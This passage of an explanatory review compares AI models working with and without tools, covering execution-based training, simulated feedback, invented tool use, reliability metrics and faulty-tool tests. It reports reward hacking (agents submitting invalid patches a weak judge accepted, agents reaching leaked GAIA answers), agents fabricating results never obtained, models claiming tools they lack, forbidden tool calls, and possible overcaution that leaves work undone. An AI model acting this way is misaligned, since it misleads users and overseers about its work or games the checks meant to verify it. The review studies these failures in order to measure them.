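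DeepSeek's results show the same effect. When the instructions encouraged tool use, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, while the other models' shares fell. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why DeepSeek made no tool calls in 35% of these runs, up from 7%. Among runs where it did use tools, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%.

Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgment about which calls to make, which may be too harsh. Making no tool call is often the right response to an improper request, so excluding those runs from the comparison removes many of the cases where the model followed the rules. In most of the simulated jobs, any call that retrieved data counted as forbidden, so a model that started using tools had few ways left to comply. Distinguishing good judgment from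 a general reluctance to act would also require knowing how often each model used tools on legitimate requests. A model that avoided tools there too would break few rules but leave the user's work undone.

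## Is the benefit in the tools or in the training?

Training affects how readily a model calls tools, and it may also explain much of the apparent benefit of tools. Most of the experiments so far compared trained models with and without tools. But developers already train some models on the results of running code. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) names Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as examples. Such a model may write better programs even without tools because its earlier attempts were run during training, as Silver and Sutton's argument about learning from consequences suggests. Training could also make a model perform worse when its tools are missing or unfamiliar.

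### Learning from execution results

Reinforcement learning from execution results repeats four steps.

1. The model makes several attempts at one task, often eight. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. Software runs each attempt and assigns a reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group.
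4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the comparison in the third step produces an "advantage" for each attempt:

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If the software wrongly passes one of the failures, that attempt's advantage becomes 1.29, and the model learns to repeat a mistake. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

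Execution can supply the reward in this process, and it can also supply text that an agent reads during the attempt, such as an error message. A text-only model can benefit from the reward without ever receiving that text.

### Separating the tool from the training

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) compared the effects of tools and training, using a calculator as the tool. Their models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and software checked the final answers. The table shows the share of 1,024 new problems that each model solved in one attempt.

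| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |

Reinforcement learning added 21 to 24 points and the calculator added 6 to 9, so a model that only wrote text could get most of the improvement. But the models without a calculator had also trained without one, so the table can't show how a model performs when it loses a tool it has learned to use.

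The training mainly made the calculator model more consistent, so it needed fewer tries to solve a problem. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 73.7% of problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 74.0% after it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested the same models with and without their tool throughout training. The tool crops part of an image and enlarges it. They trained two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and only the second had explicit earlier training on this tool. Accuracy with the tool can rise because the model improves in general or because the tool helps it more:

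change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the gap between them

The researchers added up the sizes of the two changes on the right over all of training. The change in the gap made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The gap narrowed for Qwen3-VL because its accuracy improved faster without the tool than with it.

The tool also contributed almost nothing to the general improvement. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL's tool-free accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with it. The figures for Qwen3-VL were 67.8% and 68.1%. Training on questions with checkable answers seems to have improved the models whether or not it included the tool.

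Training did make the tool less harmful. With the tool, the models less often failed questions they could answer without it, but they didn't get much better at using it on their remaining hard questions. The researchers judged that Qwen2.5-VL should have called the tool in 82 of 100 sampled failures where it hadn't. In 99 failures where it had called the tool, it cropped the wrong area 52 times and cropped the right area but still answered incorrectly 37 times.

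Another test shows that an unusable tool can do harm. The researchers described the tool in the instructions but blocked the models from running it. The scores below are averages over six sets of questions. They are much lower than the trained models' scores, so they apparently come from before the new training.

| Model | No tool | Tool described but blocked | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no explicit training on the tool | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
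| Qwen3-VL, already trained on the tool | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL did worse with a working tool than with none, and the tool's description alone caused a similar loss. Qwen3-VL gained 8 points from the working tool but lost 13 when it could not run the tool. A developer who switches off a tool should therefore also remove its description from the instructions.

These percentages should not be applied to compilers and terminals. A crop shows more detail from an image the model already has, so a model with better perception may need fewer crops. But no amount of training would reveal the column name in the sales file. A failed test also shows that an answer is wrong, which a crop doesn't do. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to cropping and zooming, but their method of testing each version of a model with and without its tools would work just as well for a coding agent.

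Even among image tools, the balance between the benefits of tools and training can differ. In *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), a study of medical images, a model scored 33.0% after learning from examples without tools and 33.3% with reinforcement learning but no tools. A version taught a fixed format for calling tools, without reinforcement learning, scored 37.4%. A version that began reinforcement learning with tools before being taught how to call them scored only 31.3%.

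Training a model to use tools doesn't necessarily improve its work without them. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained models with search and Python, then tested them without either. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 91.6% on school maths problems before training and 91.4% after, even though the training had included similar problems. There was little room for improvement on that test, but scores for general knowledge and truthfulness didn't change either.

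The same models remained fairly accurate with broken tools. Kumar and colleagues made them run a search on 200 questions they could usually answer from memory, then replaced the results. The larger model's accuracy was 85.5% with real results, 83.0% with no results, 79.5% with an irrelevant passage and 78.0% with garbled text.

### Whether feedback in training has to be real

Running software for millions of practice attempts is slow and expensive, so some developers use a language model to predict what the software would return. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared this text simulation with the working software of WebShop, a mock online shop built for research. The agent had to buy a product that met every stated requirement. Each training schedule had 150 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update.

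| Training schedule | Practice in the working shop | Success on 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working shop only | 100% | 63.5% |
| Simulation only | 0% | 56.5% |
| Random half of the tasks in each | 50% | 61.0% |
| 75 updates in the shop, then simulation | 50% | 58.5% |
| 75 updates in simulation, then the shop | 50% | 62.5% |
| 30 updates in the shop, then a decreasing share | 60% | 64.5% |
| 30 updates in the shop, then an increasing share | 60% | 67.0% |
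| 30 updates in the shop, then a random half | 60% | 68.5% |

The three schedules that began with 30 updates in the working shop and then mixed real and simulated feedback did better than training on either kind alone. Mao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds complement each other, and that training should start with real feedback and keep some of it later.

The evidence for putting real feedback later is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the schedules. Among the schedules with equal practice in the shop, those that ended there did better than those that ended in simulation. The simulation's errors suggest that this is because the agent was increasingly learning to make purchases that only the simulation would accept. In 1,024 sampled attempts, the simulation wrongly accepted 37 purchases after 30 updates of simulated training and 131 after 75, while wrong rejections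 stayed between 8 and 12.

But Mao and colleagues ran each schedule only once, and with 200 test tasks, chance alone could move a score by about seven points either way. The best schedule scored 52.5% at update 120 and 68.5% at update 150. Training in the working shop alone peaked at 66.0% at update 90, after using as much real practice as the mixed schedules did in total.

It is less clear whether the benefit comes from real rewards or real pages. In one test, the agent continued training on simulated pages for 30 more updates. It reached 60.0% when the working shop decided the rewards and 51.0% when the simulation did. In another test, half of the tasks switched to real feedback after 75 simulated updates. The agent reached 63.5% with both real pages and real rewards, but 54.0% with real rewards alone, slightly less than with simulation throughout.

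*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested simulation in a setting closer to compilers and terminals. Its agents read and edited real files, but a language model predicted the output whenever an agent ran a program or a test. The researchers trained one model on 5,700 runs recorded with real execution and another on 5,700 with simulated execution. The first resolved 51.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and the second 52.2%, a difference of four issues. Both models learned by imitating stronger agents, whose skill may have mattered more than the accuracy of each error message.

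Simulation was a poorer substitute when an agent was doing the work. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of issues with real execution and 60.2% with the best simulator, even though the simulator had access to a correct patch that the agent could not see. Because the agent was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that accurate feedback helps during the task itself. The simulators were trained on records of real execution, so even training with a simulator depended indirectly on real execution.

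A learned judge can also supplement real tests. The one built by Shum and colleagues reads the record of an agent's run, without executing anything, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the issue is to be resolved. During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward was

- 1 + the judge's score, if the tests passed
- the judge's score, if the tests failed
- the judge's score − 0.5, if the agent did not finish

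With this combined reward, the trained agent resolved 54.8% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 51.8% with test results alone. When every attempt fails, test results alone give each one an advantage of zero, but the judge's scores can still differ between them. A failed attempt never ranks above one that passed, because the reward is at most 1 for a failure and at least 1 for a pass.

The three-point difference is only 15 issues, and each agent had one attempt per issue. But the combined reward also came first on four other sets of tasks. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at the command line, the agent scored 32.5% with the combined reward, 31.3% with the judge alone and 30.0% with test results alone. With a poorly calibrated judge it scored 15.0%, so a bad judge lowered the score far more than a good one raised it. Sun and colleagues saw a similar failure with a weaker simulated judge.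 After about 20 training steps, their agent began submitting short, invalid patches that the judge accepted.

The result suggests that a pass-or-fail score leaves out some of what a developer could learn from an attempt. It does not make execution unnecessary, since Shum and colleagues trained their judge on runs labelled by real tests, and their agents used working tools throughout.

### Training that leads models to invent tools

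A model that has learned to work with tools may behave in a plain chat as if it still had them. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that require a particular tool, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. Another language model counted a response as invented tool use if it claimed to use a missing tool, used the irrelevant one, or answered as though it had the information.

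The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks that required tools. One version reasoned in text before each tool call, and the other called tools directly.

| Model | Invented tool use, no tools | Invented tool use, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
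| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The rates also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school maths problems, without tools, so the cause can't simply be too much practice at calling tools. The model hadn't broadly lost its ability to follow instructions either. Its scores on two tests of that ability fell from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, while its score on a separate test of tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

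Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning, since the two trained versions differed only in the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned also learned much more of the task, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more. Another possible cause is that all the training problems had answers, so the model was never rewarded for responding that it couldn't answer. Yin and colleagues did not test whether rewarding accurate confidence would help.

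Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Without tools, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. It was 1.0% for the standard version of Kimi K2 and 4.4% for the reasoning version. These pairs may differ in more than reasoning, but Qwen3 is a closer comparison because users can turn its reasoning on or off. The rate for its 32-billion-parameter version was 5.1% with reasoning off and 8.8% with it on. The 90.2% is therefore a poor estimate for a typical commercial model.

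Instructing the small model not to use tools that weren't provided barely helped. The rate at which it tried to use tools when it had none fell from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses, which rewarded both honest refusals and correct tool calls, lowered that rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the original tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

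## Evaluations that could separate the two settings

Developers usually test chat and tool use on different tasks, so most published scores cannot show whether tools make a model more reliable. If a model answers 90% of the questions in a chat benchmark correctly but completes 60% of the tasks in an agent benchmark, the questions may simply be easier. Comparing confidence has the same problem. If the model always states 75% confidence, it is 15 points underconfident in chat and 15 points overconfident as an agent, only because its accuracy differs.

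Running the same tasks with and without tools is better, but comparing only those two scores can still be misleading. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school maths problems, most of them padded with distracting text. GPT-4.1 mini solved 90.7% by reasoning in text and 76.6% with a calculator, which suggests that the calculator reduced its accuracy. The study also tested two settings between these.

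| Setting | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 90.7% | 91.4% | 85.4% |
| Instructions in tool-calling format, but no tool | 86.8% | 78.6% | 84.8% |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 48.8% | 50.9% | 30.6% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 28 points higher with real calculator results than with empty ones, but working through tool calls had lowered its score by 38 points. Comparing only text and the working calculator would hide both effects. These models are small or older, and models with more training in tool use may lose fewer points.

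### Tasks that both settings can attempt

Some tasks are unfair to a text-only model, such as moving files between folders or writing the sales program without knowing the column names. Comparisons on these tasks mostly measure access to the user's files, not what the model learns from its failures. Researchers can make some of these tasks fair by giving the model the agent's starting files and examples in every condition. When a task calls for an action, the text-only model can write out the exact commands for researchers to run afterwards. This would have made the two settings of the bank-transfer experiment more comparable.

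The tasks also need to leave room for tools to improve the results. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two image agents and found that models without tools also solved 93% and 96% of the problems that the agents solved with tools. Tools can add little on problems that models already solve without them, however good the feedback is.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, used more suitable tasks. Their 1,113 problems, such as sorting lists or finding routes through a network, each had one checkable answer that a model could in principle work out in text. Six models solved 17.2% of the problems by reasoning in prose, 17.4% by writing a Python program and working through it themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs. The models received no error messages and had no chance to revise, so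 the gain came from exact calculation rather than from learning from failure.

Researchers can measure the effect of feedback alone by choosing tasks that ask for a program and running the final program from every condition. The text-only model then benefits from exact calculation just as the agent does, so the conditions differ only in the feedback the model received while writing the program.

These requirements exclude many of the tasks people use agents for, such as finding a bug in a codebase too large to fit in a prompt. Researchers can compare agents with each other on these tasks, but not with text-only use.

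### Five conditions for one model

A fuller evaluation would give one model the same tasks and starting information in five conditions. The last condition has two versions.

| Condition | What the model gets | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | One attempt and no tools | | |
| Text only, equal effort | As many attempts and as much computation as the agent | Text only | Extra attempts and computation |
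| Tools described but not runnable | The agent's instructions and list of tools | Text only | The instructions and tool-calling format |
| Tools with true feedback | Working tools and their real results | Text only, equal effort | What a user gains by giving the same effort to an agent |
| Tools with feedback withheld | The same loop, with a neutral reply to each call | True feedback | The information in the results |
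| Tools with feedback falsified | The same loop, with misleading results | Feedback withheld | The harm from trusting false results |

None of the studies described here used all five conditions, but several used some. The study of image cropping and zooming, for instance, described a tool to both models but blocked its use, which lowered their accuracy.

Equal effort is the hardest condition to set up fairly, because someone has to choose among the text-only attempts. If researchers choose with the held-out tests, they give the text-only model help that no user could provide. Letting the model choose is more realistic, although always picking the best attempt gives a useful upper limit. Researchers also have to decide what "equal" means, since two conditions with the same number of generated tokens can differ greatly in how much text the model reads.

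*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared methods on 15 hard coding tasks, giving Claude Sonnet 4 the same token budget for each. When the model made separate attempts and the best one was always chosen, its success rate levelled off at 86.7%. When it revised its code using test feedback, the rate reached 100%, a difference of only two tasks. The same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score, so the experiment does not show whether the repaired programs would have passed tests the model had not seen.

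More reasoning does not always replace a tool. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a benchmark of 200 questions for agents that use a chemistry simulator. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made four models generate 29 to 141 times as much text, but the extra reasoning did not make up for being unable to run the simulator.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) shows why an evaluation needs both an equal-effort condition and a condition without real feedback. İşcan gave a small model four more attempts, under different conditions, in 290 cases where it had already failed a programming task eight times. Success required passing both visible and hidden tests.

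| What the model saw on its new attempts | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and facts from the test run | 26 |
| Its failed program and generic remarks in the same layout | 11 |

Facts from the test run helped much more than generic remarks, but models that saw them solved no more cases than models that started afresh with only the task. The first comparison alone would make feedback look clearly successful, while the second alone would make it look useless. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the advantage over generic remarks reversed in a small sample of other tasks, so the results provide little evidence about current agents.

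Withholding feedback also tests something different from falsifying it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions, tools and loop the same and changed only what the tools returned. In a pilot with a calculator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 83% of maths problems with true results, 52% with none and 14% with false ones. The 69-point gap between true and false results combines a 31-point benefit from true information with a 38-point loss from misleading information. In the same study, on questions that required searching, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with true results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with results from the wrong pages.

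A model whose feedback is withheld may waste effort on calls that return nothing, as the models with the useless calculator seem to have done. Comparing true feedback only with withheld feedback can therefore overstate a tool's value to a user who could have asked for a text answer.

False feedback should look like real feedback. Otherwise, the model may react to its strange appearance. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes one way to do this. The real feedback listed which software faults each of the model's earlier tests had caught. The false feedback kept the same layout and length of history but randomly reassigned the faults to the tests.

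### What to measure in each condition

The same held-out tests should judge the final work in every condition, after researchers have checked them against the request.

Researchers should ask the model for its confidence at the same points in every condition, such as before the first attempt, after each draft and at the end. In the tool conditions, they should also ask immediately before and after each test result. If real failures make confidence more accurate, discrimination should improve more after true results than after neutral replies. A general fall in confidence would not show that confidence had become more accurate.

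Evaluators should then compare the model's final message with the harness's log in every condition. In text-only conditions the log contains no test runs, so any claim by the model that it ran the program is false.

Repeated runs show whether success is dependable. If a model has made *n* runs at a task and *c* succeeded, researchers can estimate pass@k (at least one success in *k* runs) and pass^k (success in all *k*) by considering every way of choosing *k* of those runs:

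pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If three of five runs succeed, there are ten pairs. One pair contains only failures and three contain only successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

The two scores can favour different settings. Suppose a model always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks in text-only use, but with tools has a 70% chance of solving each task on each run.

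| | Text only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 60% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 97% |
| pass^3 | 60% | 34% |
| pass@5 | 60% | over 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 17% |

The agent is the better choice for a user who can recognise a good result and discard the others, but the text-only model is better if the user needs the same job done correctly every day without checking it.

### The Princeton reliability study

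In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 14 models on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

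Their twelve metrics cover the four parts of reliability:

- consistency in outcomes, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions and in the resources used
- robustness to tool faults, to changes in the software environment and to rewording of the request
- predictability, measured by calibration, discrimination and the Brier score
- safety, measured by how often agents broke rules and how much harm this caused

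Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* later added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. Calibration scores, where 1 is perfect, range from 0.36 to 0.93, while AUROC ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. (If the tracker gives ties no credit, as the formula in the paper does, these figures understate discrimination.)

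The overall score has risen slowly partly because one of the three measures it averages has little room to improve. Those measures are consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent in the tracker. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They add that reliability's progress, though slower than accuracy's, is not necessarily slow in absolute terms. A straight-line projection would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

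The researchers also corrected their measure of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake. The original formula gave a task zero unless all of its runs had the same outcome. The new one is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds four times out of five now scores 0.36 on that task instead of 0. The blog post's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency comes from the old formula, and the tracker's current range is 0.55 to 0.87.

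Most agents tolerated tool faults well. The researchers gave tools a 20% chance of failing, with problems such as timeouts and login errors, and divided each agent's accuracy under these faults by its normal accuracy. Most agents in the tracker score at least 0.95. But this ratio measures only how much accuracy an agent loses, so the least accurate agent has a perfect score even though it completes only 17% of tasks. Rewording the request hurt many agents more than tool faults did.

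Every system in the study uses tools, so the study cannot show whether tools made any of them more reliable. A comparison with text-only use could use most of the same metrics, including outcome consistency, sensitivity to wording, calibration and discrimination. The metrics for robustness to tool faults and for the order of tool calls have no text-only equivalent.

The study also found that agents on GAIA could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that some went to websites that had copies of them. The researchers have since blocked these routes. Leaks like these would bias a comparison of the two settings by making tools look better than they are, because a text-only model could not use them.

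### Tests with faulty tools

Most of the faults in the Princeton study produced a visible error. Tools can also return wrong results that look normal, and these test whether an agent checks what it receives.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers to simple sums, for example with one digit changed. The models often copied these answers and were far less accurate than they were without a calculator. A warning that the tool could be wrong helped several of them. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

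*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) extended this to agents working on longer tasks. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, did 24 tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as trading and booking travel. In most trials, one tool call failed. The agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when it was an explicit error and 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Kraishan told two models to check every result, but this did not help. Kraishan suggests that a model may find it harder to notice a wrong value in the middle of a task than when asked to judge a single output.

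Fault tests need repeated runs without faults as a baseline, as Kraishan's measure of recovery shows. An agent recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as in a run without faults. Two runs without faults matched 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% recovery rate after a timeout was only slightly below the baseline. Only the permanent loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Silent wrong values seemed almost harmless by this measure, at 60.4%, partly because a wrong value that an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing the system.

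Checking reports against the log would catch some of that harm. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that after a tool fault, 6% to 26% of runs ended with the agent confidently giving a result it had never obtained. When a tool returned partial data, the rate reached 38%. When a tool rejected a request outright, agents more often reported the failure.

A text-only condition also lets evaluators measure how often a faulty tool replaces an answer the model would have got right alone. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on arithmetic with a code interpreter whose output they had altered. When the false result was off by no more than a factor of two, the models gave it as their answer on an average of 33.5% of the problems they had solved without tools. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of the problems alone but accepted the false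 result on 49.1% of those. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as accurate alone but accepted the false result on 7.1% of the problems it had solved. Unlike Kraishan's instruction, prompts that told these models to verify results reduced the problem.

Fault tests should also include both temporary and lasting errors, because persistence affects whether agents recover. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) found that silent errors in data tools lowered success on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 points. Ordinary retries helped when only one result was wrong, but when the tool kept returning wrong results, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking it.

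### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose researchers run 100 tasks once in text only and once with true feedback, with equal effort in both. Only tasks solved in one setting but not the other show which setting is better. If the settings are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to favour one as the other. An exact McNemar test uses this assumption to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, the result is statistically significant if that probability is below 5%.

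| Tasks with different outcomes | Smallest significant split | Observed difference | True difference with about an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 points | 13 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 14 points | 18 points |

The last column is the one to use when planning a study, because results vary from sample to sample. With 100 tasks, researchers would probably detect an effect as large as Tong and colleagues found, where execution alone succeeded in 33% of cases and the model alone in under 2%. They would probably miss a gain of five percentage points. If outcomes differed between the two settings on a fifth of tasks, detecting that gain with 80% probability would take more than 600 tasks.

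Testing both settings on the same tasks makes smaller differences detectable. With two different sets of 100 tasks and success rates near 50%, the true difference would have to be about 20 points to be detected reliably. Using the same tasks also let İşcan detect a six-point difference between starting afresh and seeing the failed program. Outcomes differed in 32 of the 290 cases, with 25 favoring one condition and 7 the other.

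Running each task five times reduces the effect of luck on individual tasks, but 500 runs of the same 100 tasks give less information than 500 separate tasks would. Testing several comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers made all five comparisons in the design and lowered the threshold from 5% to 1% to compensate, 20 tasks with different outcomes would have to split at least 17 to 3 to be statistically significant, a difference of 14 points. Measuring discrimination precisely can take even more tasks, since the intervals were wide in Kaddour and colleagues' study of 100 tasks.
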